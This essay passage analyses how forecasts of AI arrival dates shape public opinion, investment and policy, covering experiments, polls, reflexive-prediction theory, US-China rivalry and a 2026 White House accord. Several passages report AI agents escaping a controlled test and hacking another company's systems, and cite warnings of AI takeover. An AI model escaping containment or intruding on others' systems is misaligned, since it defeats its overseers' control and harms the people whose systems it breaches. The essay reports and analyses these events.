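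Only the most distant of the three dates, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, the reverse of what construal level theory predicts. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than the earlier dates.

The result may also have been due to chance. If each of the three comparisons with the fourth group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is roughly 14%. A significant effect for 2060 and a nonsignificant one for 2026 also don't prove that the 2060 date worried people *more* than the 2026 date did, since the two effects could be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold.

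### Why nearer dates had so little effect

The most natural explanation is that readers didn't believe the date. In March 2024, 2026 was less than three years away, and a reader with an ordinary office job might well have dismissed the idea that AI would replace software engineers, teachers and nurses by then. Construal level theory can accommodate this, because it treats unlikely events as distant in much the same way as far-off ones. Saying "2026" may have made the event seem sooner but less plausible. If so, the experiment shows the effect of hearing an early date, which may be very different from the effect of believing one.

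The study can't confirm that disbelief explains its results because, as UC Merced notes, it didn't test how credible people found expert forecasts. Disbelief is also a more plausible explanation for 2026 than for 2030, which was a fairly common expert forecast at the time. And in the AIMS survey the year before, the typical American who gave a date for AGI thought it was only two years away. But people can easily believe that something called AGI will arrive soon without believing it will replace nurses.

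Perhaps participants had already heard what the texts told them, since ChatGPT had been out for sixteen months and news about AI and jobs was widespread. But people who read any of the three texts did become more concerned, so at least some could still be persuaded. Worry also had room to grow. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) surveyed 4,890 American adults a few months later and found that 60% worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

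The dates may have been too small a part of the text. A reader who skims a paragraph about experts, robots and lost jobs could easily miss the year, or forget it before reaching the questions. The rise in concern across the three groups might then come from the list of threatened professions rather than the timing. An earlier American survey, described in GovAI's *Trend across time*, also suggests that people pay little attention to years. Answers about automation's effect on jobs didn't differ significantly between time horizons.

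The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be

1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. A nearer date could have raised support for a policy by three or four points without Menon and Zhang being able to tell. The ratings they used may have been more sensitive than a yes-or-no question, but the results are better evidence against a large effect than against any effect at all.

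The lack of any change in policy views may have more to do with the policies than with the dates. People's opinions of a basic income depend on what they think about taxes, work and the role of government, and one paragraph about AI is unlikely to change those views. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports three earlier experiments by Zhang that didn't raise the question of dates. In those too, making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

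Menon and Zhang also asked only about jobs. Someone who hears that AI might escape human control by 2030 can't respond by retraining, and might want the government to stop companies from building it. Of the policies in the experiment, limits on automation come closest to a slowdown, but they restrict how employers use AI, not how fast laboratories develop it. So the experiment doesn't show whether an early date would increase support for a pause.

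### Experiments with stories instead of dates

A larger experiment found that a short text can change what people want from politicians, at least for a while. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a made-up politician's statement about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about what they had read correctly before they could continue.

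Battiston and colleagues then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

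Of the people who had read nothing, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The pessimistic statement raised this already high demand for intervention but didn't make people more willing to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is a little too broad, since only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign.

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Most of the experiments here measure what people say a minute or two after reading something, so their results may not show what people would do.

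The effects on policy views didn't last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. Unusually big news in between, including an American election and the fall of the German government, may have weakened the statements' effect. Even so, a campaign that relied on people reading one text once would probably achieve very little.

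The comparison with Menon and Zhang isn't exact. Battiston and colleagues changed the whole story about AI, including whether it would be good or bad, whereas Menon and Zhang changed only the year. Battiston and colleagues also asked a more general question, whether politicians should intervene, which is easier to agree with than a particular tax or payment. Their groups were over four times as large, so they could detect smaller changes. With groups as small as Menon and Zhang's, even an effect of 6.7 points would have had only about a two-in-three chance of being statistically significant.

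Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared different warnings about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times, in different combinations.

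Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Messages about concrete risks also worked better than appeals to a consensus.

This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them compelling, but it can't show that any of them changes anyone's mind. The ranking could be the same whether all the messages persuaded many people or none did. Most of the team worked for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy, so they had an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in which message it was.

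Jobs were the most compelling theme, yet in Menon and Zhang's experiment a nearer date for job losses had almost no effect. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason. People cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the risk to them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Others may not see what anyone could do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told a reporter in 2026 that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone in his position is already worried, and hearing an earlier date wouldn't help him decide what to do.

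Warnings about extinction have some effect. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's risks. Reading about future catastrophes raised concern about them, although people remained more worried about present harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. The results did not support the common complaint that talk of doomsday distracts people from those present harms.

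### Opinion in autumn 2026

If people ignore early dates because they don't believe them, seeing powerful AI for themselves might change more minds than any forecast. *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, argues that most people who dismiss the danger do so because they don't expect real AGI soon, so visible proof that they were wrong could change opinion on a huge scale.

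September 2026 looked like a partial test. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A researcher then quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

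Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Only 11% thought AI was having a positive effect on society, while 39% thought the effect was negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March.

The three-point rise may not be real. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly 3.8 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life were much the same in March and September.

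The 55% isn't evidence of a shift either, because Americans supported slowing AI long before that autumn. In mid-2023, 71% of AIMS respondents agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development. Support hasn't necessarily fallen since, because the AIMS question invited agreement while the Reuters/Ipsos question offered a choice. Attributing the 55% to September's news would require an earlier answer to the same Reuters/Ipsos question.

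The share of people who think AI is moving too fast rose from 49% in the AIMS survey of mid-2023 to 63% in Pew's survey of February 2026. AP-NORC's poll in late September found almost the same figure as Pew's, so the increase apparently came before the autumn, and the September news doesn't seem to have caused a wave of alarm.

The news may have changed what people worry about, or how much they care, more than how many of them are worried. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had found that messages about extinction were far less compelling than messages about jobs. These results don't establish that fear of losing control had caught up with concern about jobs, because only Trippenbach and colleagues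 made people choose between their concerns, and "human control" is a much milder phrase than "extinction".

It's impossible to say how much of the autumn's effect, if any, was due to dates. Hubinger's warning combined a time frame, a probability and a frightening outcome, and it came from someone who worked for the company building the technology. The warning that came with the resignation may have been more convincing than a forecast from someone with nothing to lose, because the speaker had given up a job. The hacking had actually happened, so it could alarm people who had no view about when AGI will arrive. All of this reached the public within a few months, along with local arguments about data centres and a midterm election campaign. The best-known forecast of the season, Lifland and colleagues' return to 2027, came out in November, too late to affect any of these polls.

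More frequent polling would make it slightly easier to tell which events change public opinion. For *Americans' Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) built an automated system that asks new people every day whether they support further development of AI. It had produced 214 daily estimates by November 2024. If support dropped suddenly the day after a resignation, with no other AI news that week, that would be decent evidence that the resignation caused the drop. In a month like September 2026, with several stories running at once, it would be hard to tell which one caused a change, even with daily figures.

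An experiment could better test whether hearing a date changes minds. Researchers could give everyone the same basic warning but randomly vary whether it includes a date, whether it mentions a real incident, and whether it comes from a researcher who has resigned or a sitting chief executive. They would also need to ask people whether they believed the warning, and ask again a few months later.

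## How forecasts, public reaction and policy act on one another

Forecasts can affect when AI arrives without changing most people's opinions, as long as they influence people who can speed up or slow down development, such as investors, company leaders and politicians. A forecaster who ignores how these people will react to the forecast may therefore get the date wrong.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

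The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described an imaginary bank that was sound until a rumour spread that it was about to fail. Its customers rushed to take out their money, and since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank failed. Predictions about nature don't affect what they predict, and Merton gave the example of Halley's comet, which keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers say about its return.

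Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false at first. Such a prophecy is hard to expose because the person who made it can point to the outcome as proof. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true. Later writers often drop the requirement that the prophecy start out false. In this broader sense, a forecast is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the event more likely, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes the event less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give traffic as an everyday example of a self-defeating forecast. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

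Moore's law is a famous self-fulfilling forecast in computing. It began when Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The chip industry then built its plans around the trend, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the trend.

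AGI forecasts might coordinate companies as forecasts in the chip industry did, but less precisely. Chip makers agreed on what they were counting and published shared plans for reaching the next step. AI companies don't agree on what AGI is, so a forecast date gives them a reason to hurry but doesn't specify what to build.

### A published forecast that still comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because people would react to any forecast that carried enough authority, and their reaction would make it wrong. If the forecaster corrected the forecast to allow for their reaction, they would react to the correction, and so on without end.

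In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in a paper about prices. Herbert Simon, who would soon predict that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, replied the same year in a paper about election forecasts. Both papers showed that a forecaster can often find a forecast that will be right after people have reacted to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. If *f* is the published probability and *R(f)* is the true probability once people have reacted, the forecaster needs a value of *f* for which *R(f)* = *f*. When the forecast is 0%, the true probability can't be lower, and when the forecast is 100%, it can't be higher. So if the true probability changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal somewhere.

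Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows development down. An effective slowdown would remove three-quarters of that chance, leaving 15%. Suppose also that the more likely people think the milestone is, the more likely they are to bring about a slowdown, so that the chance of a slowdown equals the published forecast. Then

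R(f) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.75f).

| Published forecast | Chance of a slowdown | True chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 51% |
| 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 60% | 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 24% |

A forecaster who publishes 60% makes the true chance 33%. To find the forecast that stays right, set *R(f)* equal to *f*:

f = 0.6 − 0.45f, so f = 0.6 / 1.45 ≈ 41%.

If the forecaster kept correcting the forecast, it would go from 60% to 33%, then 45%, then 40%, and settle close to 41%. But a forecaster who knows how people will react can work out the 41% beforehand and publish it first, so the theorem doesn't depend on these corrections. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) makes this point in reply to a philosopher who thought it did.

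*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the right forecast is different for every level of belief, so the 1954 result requires the forecaster to know how far people will believe the forecast. If people in the example were only half as responsive, so that a forecast of 60% gave a 30% chance of a slowdown, the forecast that stays right would be 49%. The right forecast would be 60% if everyone ignored it. Nobody has measured this response for AI. In Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's experiment, nearer dates barely changed people's views on policy. This suggests that the response may be weak among the general public, but it is little evidence about investors or ministers.

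Sometimes every forecast that could be published would be wrong. Suppose a government is certain to impose the slowdown if the published forecast is 50% or more, and certain to do nothing otherwise. Any forecast of 50% or more would then make the true chance 15%, and any lower forecast would make it 60%. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) maintained that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct version, but *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) had found that one may fail to exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

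A forecaster rarely knows exactly what would prompt a government to act. So although laws tend to either pass or fail, the probability of action, as the forecaster sees it, rises gradually as the forecast rises instead of jumping suddenly.

A forecast may be calibrated, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen half the time, and still not be the best one to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops the assumption of a smooth response and finds that calibrated forecasts can have the largest errors possible. Suppose that publishing 50% would make the outcome a coin toss, while publishing 1% would make it almost certain not to happen. Both forecasts would be calibrated, but the first would not help anyone tell whether the event will happen.

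A pair of conditional forecasts avoids much of this trouble. In the example, the forecaster could publish "60% without a slowdown and 15% with one". Public demand for a slowdown wouldn't make either figure wrong, but investment attracted by the forecast could. The pair is also more useful to a government. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show what difference their decisions would make.

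### Dates that attract money

Investors may react to the same forecast in the opposite way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast. Publicity brings in money, which raises the chance by half of the published forecast, in proportional terms:

f = 0.4 × (1 + 0.5f), so f = 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%.

A published forecast of 40% would be too low, because publishing it would raise the true chance to 48%. A forecast of 50% would still be accurate after publication, and ten of those percentage points would be due to its publication.

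Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. *Learning* means finding out how the world works, and *steering* means changing the world to fit the prediction. Most forecasters can only learn. The head of an AI company does both when they name a year for AGI, use that forecast to raise money and spend the money on building AGI. If company leaders turn out to be more accurate than outsiders, some of that accuracy may come from steering.

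*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that dates for AGI often shift with funding cycles and competition between companies. In its account, promoters describe AGI as near enough to need investment and light regulation now, but far enough away that nobody can hold them to account. The claim about nearness is hard to dispute, since companies do use near dates when they ask for money. The claim about funding cycles is weaker. In one of the paper's own examples, from 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Fourteen years later, after an enormous investment boom, another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. The two may mean different things by AGI, but the predicted date didn't get earlier as investment grew.

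It's also difficult to show that forecasts cause investment. AI companies' fast-growing revenue would attract investors even if nobody had forecast AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment as one of the more reliable signs that the industry expects rapid progress, though they warn that markets can be irrational. If forecasts attract investment, this sign is partly circular. A forecaster sees companies buying more computing power and predicts an earlier date, investors respond by putting in more money, and the companies buy still more computing power. The extra computing power can bring AGI closer, but the investment isn't independent evidence that the forecast was right.

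### The race with China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its ten key recommendations. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would assign their supplies a "DX" rating to give the project national priority. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report.

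The recommendation gives no date for AGI. It defines AGI in two different ways in one sentence, first as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The documented reason for the proposal is rivalry with China. The commissioners may have had an early date in mind, since racing China to AGI makes little sense if it is a century away, but their published argument doesn't depend on one.

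One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's report doesn't provide evidence for this, and mentions AGI only where it recommends the programme. If China wasn't racing, the proposal could have helped start the race it was meant to win. Merton used almost the same example in 1948, in which two nations believe war between them is inevitable, each treats the other's defensive preparations as a threat, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

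Palacio-Vera's analysis helps show when this is likely. It divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. In a group of trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if there was no correct private forecast beforehand, because people's expectations determine the outcome. Two governments are trackers if each would race only if the other did. A forecast that they will race may therefore lead them to race, while a credible forecast that both will hold back may lead them to hold back.

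Rivals don't always respond to each other this neatly. A government that wants AGI for economic or military reasons might race whatever its rival did, and then a forecast about the rival would change nothing. One side can also misjudge the other, as happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and used it to justify a large military build-up. The United States was in fact well ahead.

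### Politicians who heard a date

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used a forecast date more directly than the American commission had. In a speech about the European Union's budget, she said that governments negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that the European Commission now expected this in 2026.

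That was much earlier than the dates in surveys of AI researchers, although "approach" could mean many things. Von der Leyen cited the date in arguing that the next long-term budget should be flexible, because nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of it. She was not arguing for slowing AI down. A budget planner might also want flexibility after a pandemic and a war in Europe, even if AI forecasts had not changed.

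The same month, *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research, seems to have reached the American vice president, JD Vance. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* on 15 May. When Douthat interviewed Vance a few days later, Vance mentioned having read the earlier guest's paper, which he didn't name but was almost certainly *AI 2027*. *AI #117*, a post on the blog thezvi, described this as encouragement to write essays, since the vice president might read them.

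Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers concluded that *AI 2027* had failed, since its warning had reached the White House and Vance still gave the usual answer about China. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would treat a pause as an open question. Both reactions are reasonable, because *AI 2027* may have made Vance take loss of control more seriously, but he still cited China as his reason for hesitating. The interview also doesn't show whether the year in the title mattered, because Vance could have been responding to the scenario's story about what goes wrong.

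Vance was still uneasy about AI in 2026. In a podcast interview reported in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he worried about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses. Axios contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. His worries are about what people do with AI now, so a later date for AGI wouldn't remove them.

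### What changed officials' minds

Interviews show what a few prominent politicians chose to say in public. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected members of American county, city and township governments in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
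| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Hatz and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's release explains much of the rise in support for regulation, though they can't rule out other causes. Unlike a forecast, the release was something officials could see for themselves. But by 2023 they had also heard a great deal about AI in the news, including some alarming predictions, so the survey can't completely separate the effect of the release from the effect of the predictions. Still, Republicans' support rose by 25 points in a year, a far larger change than anyone has produced by showing people a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

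Officials may want regulation without being ready to write it. Across the two surveys, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed. 57% also thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. An early forecast would be most useful to people like these, if they believed it, because they could start learning before they had to decide.

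Legislators became much more active on AI after ChatGPT's release. According to Hatz and colleagues, members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law. Most of the state laws dealt with particular uses, such as faked videos in political advertising or AI in policing.

Legislators were still dealing mainly with present problems in 2026. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May of that year, examines state bills from the previous three years and finds that they concentrate on matters such as child safety and the surveillance of workers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had already warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, but the essay finds no state or federal bill designed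 for job losses on that scale.

The essay predicts that a real backlash will begin once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and people blame AI, though it describes the two-point figure as a guess. Its broader argument, that American economic policy responds to disruption instead of anticipating it, fits the evidence from local officials well. Forecasts could still have an effect. A forecast could lead officials to prepare a bill that they introduce only after something goes wrong, and an observer would then see only the event and the bill.

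### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. They said they wanted to let government regulation catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Donald Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. The calls came after OpenAI's escaped agents carried out hacking that summer and a researcher resigned from Anthropic.

Reports by the Associated Press, Reuters and Bloomberg make it possible to put Trump's statements and the government's actions in order:

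| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September | Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 29 September | Trump and AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China |
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues publish their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |
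| 19 November | Trump tells foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for carrying out the accord |

Under the accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so signing the accord didn't commit Trump to any view about when AI will surpass humans.

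The November forecast can't have caused the accord, because the accord was signed six weeks earlier. Earlier forecasts and warnings could have contributed, but the summer's incidents are a more likely cause. Safety teams and auditors are a natural response to companies losing control of their own tests. They don't slow AI development, so it would be strange to adopt them because of a forecast arrival date. This explanation of why Trump signed is inferred from the accord's timing and terms, not documented.

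Public opinion could also have played a part. The poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, which ended the day before the signing, found that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. With midterm elections five weeks away, that gave him a reason to be seen doing something. But large majorities had wanted tighter control of AI for years without getting an accord, so opinion alone can't explain why the accord came in September.

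The cause of Trump's resistance to a slowdown, competition with China, is much easier to document. He mentioned China in September and again in November. He became more willing to admit that AI has risks, but he never accepted slowing down as the answer. This helps explain why the accord consists of audits, which American companies can accept without giving up their lead.

The November forecast's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down also still holds under the accord. An auditor might find something serious enough to delay a release, but the company can continue its research in the meantime.

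Lifland and colleagues published their forecast hoping to prevent what it predicts, through a pause that leads to an international agreement. They also argue that rivalry with China is a reason for caution. If an American company soon trains the kind of AI they forecast, they think China will probably be able to steal the method for making it, and perhaps the system itself. On this view, racing to keep the technology from China could end up giving it to China. Someone who accepted their date could still conclude that American companies should improve their security and go faster.

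Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, made a similar appeal that month. According to thezvi, he thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until the companies were much better at keeping AI secure and under control. Neither appeal had produced a pause by early December, though a few weeks is too short to judge whether they will.

### How data centre protests could delay AI

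Opponents of data centres can affect the pace of AI through the permit system. Local councils can refuse planning permission, and states can withhold permits for the power stations a data centre needs. If enough of them do, companies will have less computing power than they planned, and AI may improve more slowly.

Candidates have reason to take public opinion on AI seriously. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone told each person about an imaginary Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children won candidates support from both parties' voters. Faster permits for power stations serving data centres tended to reduce support for candidates in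 the six states examined closely, though Republicans nationally were fairly neutral.

The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, so it had an interest in the result. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but it doesn't make people's answers about their own votes reliable, and Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating those answers with caution. People who learn only one fact about an imaginary candidate will probably give it more weight than they would in a real election, where they would also know the candidate's views on taxes and abortion.

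*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who thinks that opposition to data centres has more to do with local concerns than with AI. But a refused permit has the same effect on computing power whatever the reason.

That effect may be small. A company refused permission in one town can often build in another, or abroad. And while computing power is growing quickly, losing part of it causes only a short delay. Suppose that the industry's computing power triples every year, and that protests permanently reduce the total by 10%. The industry would reach any given level later by

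log(1 / 0.9) / log(3) ≈ 0.1 years,

or about five weeks. Even losing half would cost less than eight months. Protests would have a much larger effect if they reduced the rate of growth. At three times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years, and at twice a year it takes 3.3. These growth rates are only illustrative, and companies could make up for some of the lost computing power with better algorithms. But they suggest that scattered local victories would hardly change the date, while a national limit on new construction might delay it by a year or more. Some candidates were already moving in that direction. Graham Platner, who was running for the Senate in Maine, said in May 2026 that he would support "anything" that slowed the building of data centres.

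### Acting too early or too late

A government has to decide whether to act on a forecast of early arrival without knowing if it is right. The usual argument for acting is that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too soon. Suppose that preparations cost $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if advanced AI arrived by 2030. They would be worth paying for if the chance of arrival by then was above 5%, so a government could have good reason to act on the forecast even if it thought the forecast was probably wrong.

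Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument but warn that it can justify almost anything. If the possible damage is $20 trillion, the same preparations are worth paying for even when the probability of that damage is one in 2,000, and nobody can tell a chance of one in 2,000 from one in 20,000. They also think people underestimate the harm of acting early because much of it is invisible. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over new ones, restrict AI that would help defend computer networks, and discourage research whose absence nobody would notice.

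Acting early can also damage a government's credibility. If it warns of upheaval by 2027 and nothing much happens, people may ignore its next warning, even if the evidence is better. AI researchers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when their unfulfilled promises helped to end much of their funding in Britain. Even a successful warning can look like a mistake, because if a government slows AI down and the dangerous system doesn't arrive, critics can say that it was never going to. Forecasters can partly defend themselves by publishing the forecast, and the condition it depends on, before anyone acts, but they still can't prove what would have happened otherwise.

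A government that waits for certainty may act too late. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on *triggers*, observable developments that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks. METR's figures, a time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, give a rough idea of how much warning this trigger would provide. At that rate, AI would complete two-week projects (80 hours of work) half the time in about six months, and year-long projects (2,000 hours) half the time about 17 months after that.

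Seventeen months is a short time for a legislature to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024. A government that began drafting a law only after the trigger could easily finish too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI comes in the late 2020s, officials may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available. A trigger is therefore most useful if the response is already prepared, for example in a law that already sets out what companies must do once their AI passes a certain test.

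Governments also need to be able to tell when a trigger has been met. Another of Sarma and colleagues' examples is AI automating more than half of AI research, but AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure this. Even METR, which Anthropic gave inside access, couldn't publish most of its best evidence. A government might need a legal right to the data before a trigger like this could work.

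Different policies also need different amounts of warning. Sarma and colleagues would base security rules on what AI has been shown to be able to do, even if nobody is using it that way yet, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. They would let help for workers wait until jobs and wages measurably change, as long as the government had already set up a way to pay for it. They would continue supporting AI research and infrastructure regardless of the forecasts.

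That last recommendation is more controversial than the others. Sarma and colleagues want the United States to keep its lead in AI, and given that goal, steady investment is sensible on any timeline. But investment in computing infrastructure can itself bring AGI closer, as their own discussion of forecasts and funding implies. Someone who thinks a system arriving in 2027 would be too dangerous to build would want this policy, more than any of the others, to depend on when AGI is expected.

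Other preparations are useful on almost any timeline. Governments can hire people who understand AI, learn to test it and keep communicating with other countries, and little of this work would be wasted if AGI took until 2050. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that any plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. Hiring and testing easily meet this standard. A pause is harder to design because it has to begin soon enough to matter in 2027 and still have public support if AGI turns out to be twenty years away.

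## Does asking when assume that AI should come?

A government that considers pausing AI is treating its arrival as something people can choose. Someone who asks only when AI will arrive seems to have skipped that choice. The complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Asking when advanced AI will arrive treats its arrival as settled.
2. Its arrival is in fact a choice.
3. People whom such a choice affects should have a say in it.
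4. So anyone who forecasts advanced AI should also ask whether people want it.

A person could accept part of this, such as the claim that AI is a choice, and still reject the conclusion.

### Predicting AI and taking it for granted

In 2023 Vox complained that public debate covered how to control superhuman AI but not whether anyone wanted it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, found it strange that people said "We have to be really careful with AGI" rather than "We don't need AGI".

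Asking when AGI will arrive assumes that it will arrive, but not that it should. Seismologists estimate when the next big earthquake will hit San Francisco, and nobody thinks they want it to happen. The complaint about the question is right only if discussing dates also makes people forget that they could refuse AGI.

There is some evidence against this. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults when they expected superhuman AI and whether it should be developed. 49% expected it within five years, but 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. At least 13% must therefore have held both views. Some of them may still have felt that objecting was pointless. A pollster could test this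 by asking half the sample when they expect the technology before asking whether they want it, and reversing the order for the other half.

Asking when AI will arrive assumes that it will, but a forecaster can avoid that assumption by giving "never" a probability. That probability can hide whether the forecaster thinks people have a choice, though. Suppose two forecasters both say there is a 20% chance that AGI will never arrive. One doubts that it is possible, while the other is sure it's possible but thinks governments may ban it. Only the second believes that people have a decision to make, but readers see the same 20%.

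Forecasts that assume "no deliberate slowdown" mention that people could choose to slow AI down, but not how likely they are to do so. The complaint that asking "when" assumes AI should come is therefore fair about many headlines, but mostly not about careful forecasts.

### Technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along its own path and society can only adapt. If that were true of AI, asking people whether they want it would be pointless, because their answers couldn't affect whether it arrives.

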